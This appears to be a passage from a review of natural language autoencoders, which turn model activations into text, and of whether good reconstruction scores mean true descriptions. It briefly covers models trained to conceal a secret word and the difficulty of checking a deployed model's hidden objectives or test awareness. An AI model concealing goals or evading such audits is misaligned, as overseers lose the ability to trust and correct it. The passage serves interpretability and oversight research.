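The researchers call the claims in the last two rows "plausible", meaning that Claude judged them true of the input text. This differs from the sense of "plausible" that means convincing. The researchers avoid the word "true" because a claim that is true of the text might be wrong about the model's computation.

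The NLA trained from false summaries almost caught up with the normal NLA in reconstruction, while about 99% of its claims remained false. The normal NLA became less truthful as its reconstruction improved. A developer who looked only at FVE would see very little difference between the two.

Part of the explanation may be that even the false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final passage of each normal summary, which is about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have helped the reconstructor. If Claude tends to invent different falsehoods about crafts than about sport, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the falsehood.

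Training did remove some kinds of bad content. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, the verbaliser stopped producing it in fewer than 100 training steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation uses up space without helping to tell them apart, whereas a false claim that varies with the input can help.

The experiment used one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters and a fifth as many documents as the released NLA used. The Claude Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims, with a lower FVE of 0.61, so the 0.7% figure is weak evidence about Claude. But one example is enough to show that good reconstruction does not guarantee true descriptions.

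### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that one part of a description identifies the activation and another states what it does. Suppose an NLA's description states that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case deleting the second would not change the score. If the second part does improve the score, it does so by moving the reconstruction closer to the right vector, and a false claim about the activation's purpose that moved it equally close would score just as well.

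They compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to pick the right person out of a line-up. The identification does not show that the witness is right about what the suspect did. In the Dallas example, by contrast, researchers tested what the "Texas" features did by replacing them and checking Claude's answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, but they tested only claims about the input text, so the finding does not answer this argument. They say that the result does not cover claims about the model's thinking.

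Denamganaï proves a more general version of the point. If a verbaliser swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading, every reconstruction would stay the same, and so would every score based on it. But a person reading the text would wrongly conclude that Claude plans to rhyme on "mouse". Reconstruction scores therefore cannot guarantee what a reader will learn. The proof does not show that real NLAs swap words like this, and the tests with paraphrases and French suggest that Claude's mostly do not.

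### Descriptions as hypotheses

The best reply is that nobody has to rely on the reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present NLAs as a way to generate hypotheses, and they backed up each case study with another method, such as steering, an analysis of features or a search of the training data. For this purpose, a description only needs to be right often enough to be worth checking. Reading a description also has an advantage over asking a tool a direct question, since a question can suggest its own answer. The researchers would probably not have thought to ask whether Claude had mistaken an English speaker for a Russian one.

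Šekrst and Geld accept this defence but argue that it works best for the least important questions. Researchers can check a hypothesis about a rhyme or a strange reply, but they may have no independent way to check one about a deployed model's hidden objectives or its awareness of tests.

These cases are less distinct than this suggests, because researchers found the faulty data in the language-switching case even though it involved a production model. The objection is strongest for a belief that leaves no trace in the training data and has no effect on behaviour that researchers can elicit.

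NLAs also do well on some questions with known answers. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied them to models trained to conceal a secret word. The NLAs' descriptions of how such a model's activations differed from the original model's revealed the word in most cases.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess an author's age group, an author's native language or the period of a book. They worded each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The activations therefore seem to contain information that the model does not report when asked.

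The verbaliser might still have inferred some of these answers itself. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026) found that methods of this kind can pass earlier benchmarks without access to the target model's internals. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model may gain less from the descriptions.

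### Testing and improving single claims

A later paper, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), tests individual claims instead of whole descriptions. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. For the public Qwen2.5-7B NLA, it got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. That figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases in which the activation was known to contain a topic. Still, the reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend more on the gist than on the details.

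Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that more than 75% of the claims from each of four public NLAs had no support in the input text or contradicted it. When they trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat for Claude. The descriptions were still informative, since a language model that read only a description from a public NLA could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Their measure counts a correct claim about the model's plans as unsupported if the plan is not in the text, so it does not measure unfaithfulness.

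They also changed the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that rules out east and west is informative, but it does not improve the best single guess, because north and south cancel out, so the ordinary loss does not reward it. Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise, so ruling out two directions now increases the reward. For Gemma-3-12B, 60.8% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 77.8% under the ordinary method, and the descriptions were about as useful.

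A more direct approach is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing did this for the last 50 steps of training, with Claude as the judge, and substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from the activation, then have a separate model answer questions about it, so that a reader can inspect the reconstructed text. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and up to 9.3 points more of the details than the strongest earlier method.

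These changes make descriptions more accurate about the input, which an auditor can usually read anyway. Bazzani and Mossing's judge neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them. Neither their improvements nor longer training helped much on their test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. This fits CHIVE's finding that NLAs gave no uplift.

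Denamganaï tested what readers can learn from the descriptions more directly. A language model had to pick a true account of a conversation from a line-up in which the other accounts contained one or two false details. Some line-ups gave the answer away, so the score measures how much the evidence helped:

gain = (score − score with another conversation's evidence) / (1 − score with another conversation's evidence)

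With NLA text, the gain was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% with the transcript. Readers did much better when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, so the descriptions were good for identifying which conversation an activation came from but poor for settling the details. In a further test, a simple probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the model's answer, but readers of the NLA text recovered little of this information because the verbaliser had left most of it out.

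Dingeto proposes training the target model instead, so that chosen facts remain easy for a simple probe to read. Developers can then use the probe to check a verbaliser's claims about those facts. On a small language model, the probe ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. But developers have to choose the facts in advance, which they cannot do for an objective that nobody suspects.

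Šekrst and Geld suggest testing claims about what an activation does by extending the method that changed Claude's rhyme. A researcher would edit only the clause about purpose and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the result does not change, the score does not support the clause, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If the result does change, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the edited clause predicts. This test could refute a false clause, and it would be practical to run on many descriptions. It would not settle every case, since the "reward" edit passed a similar test and it was still unclear whether Claude had a belief about rewards or was responding to something like an instruction.
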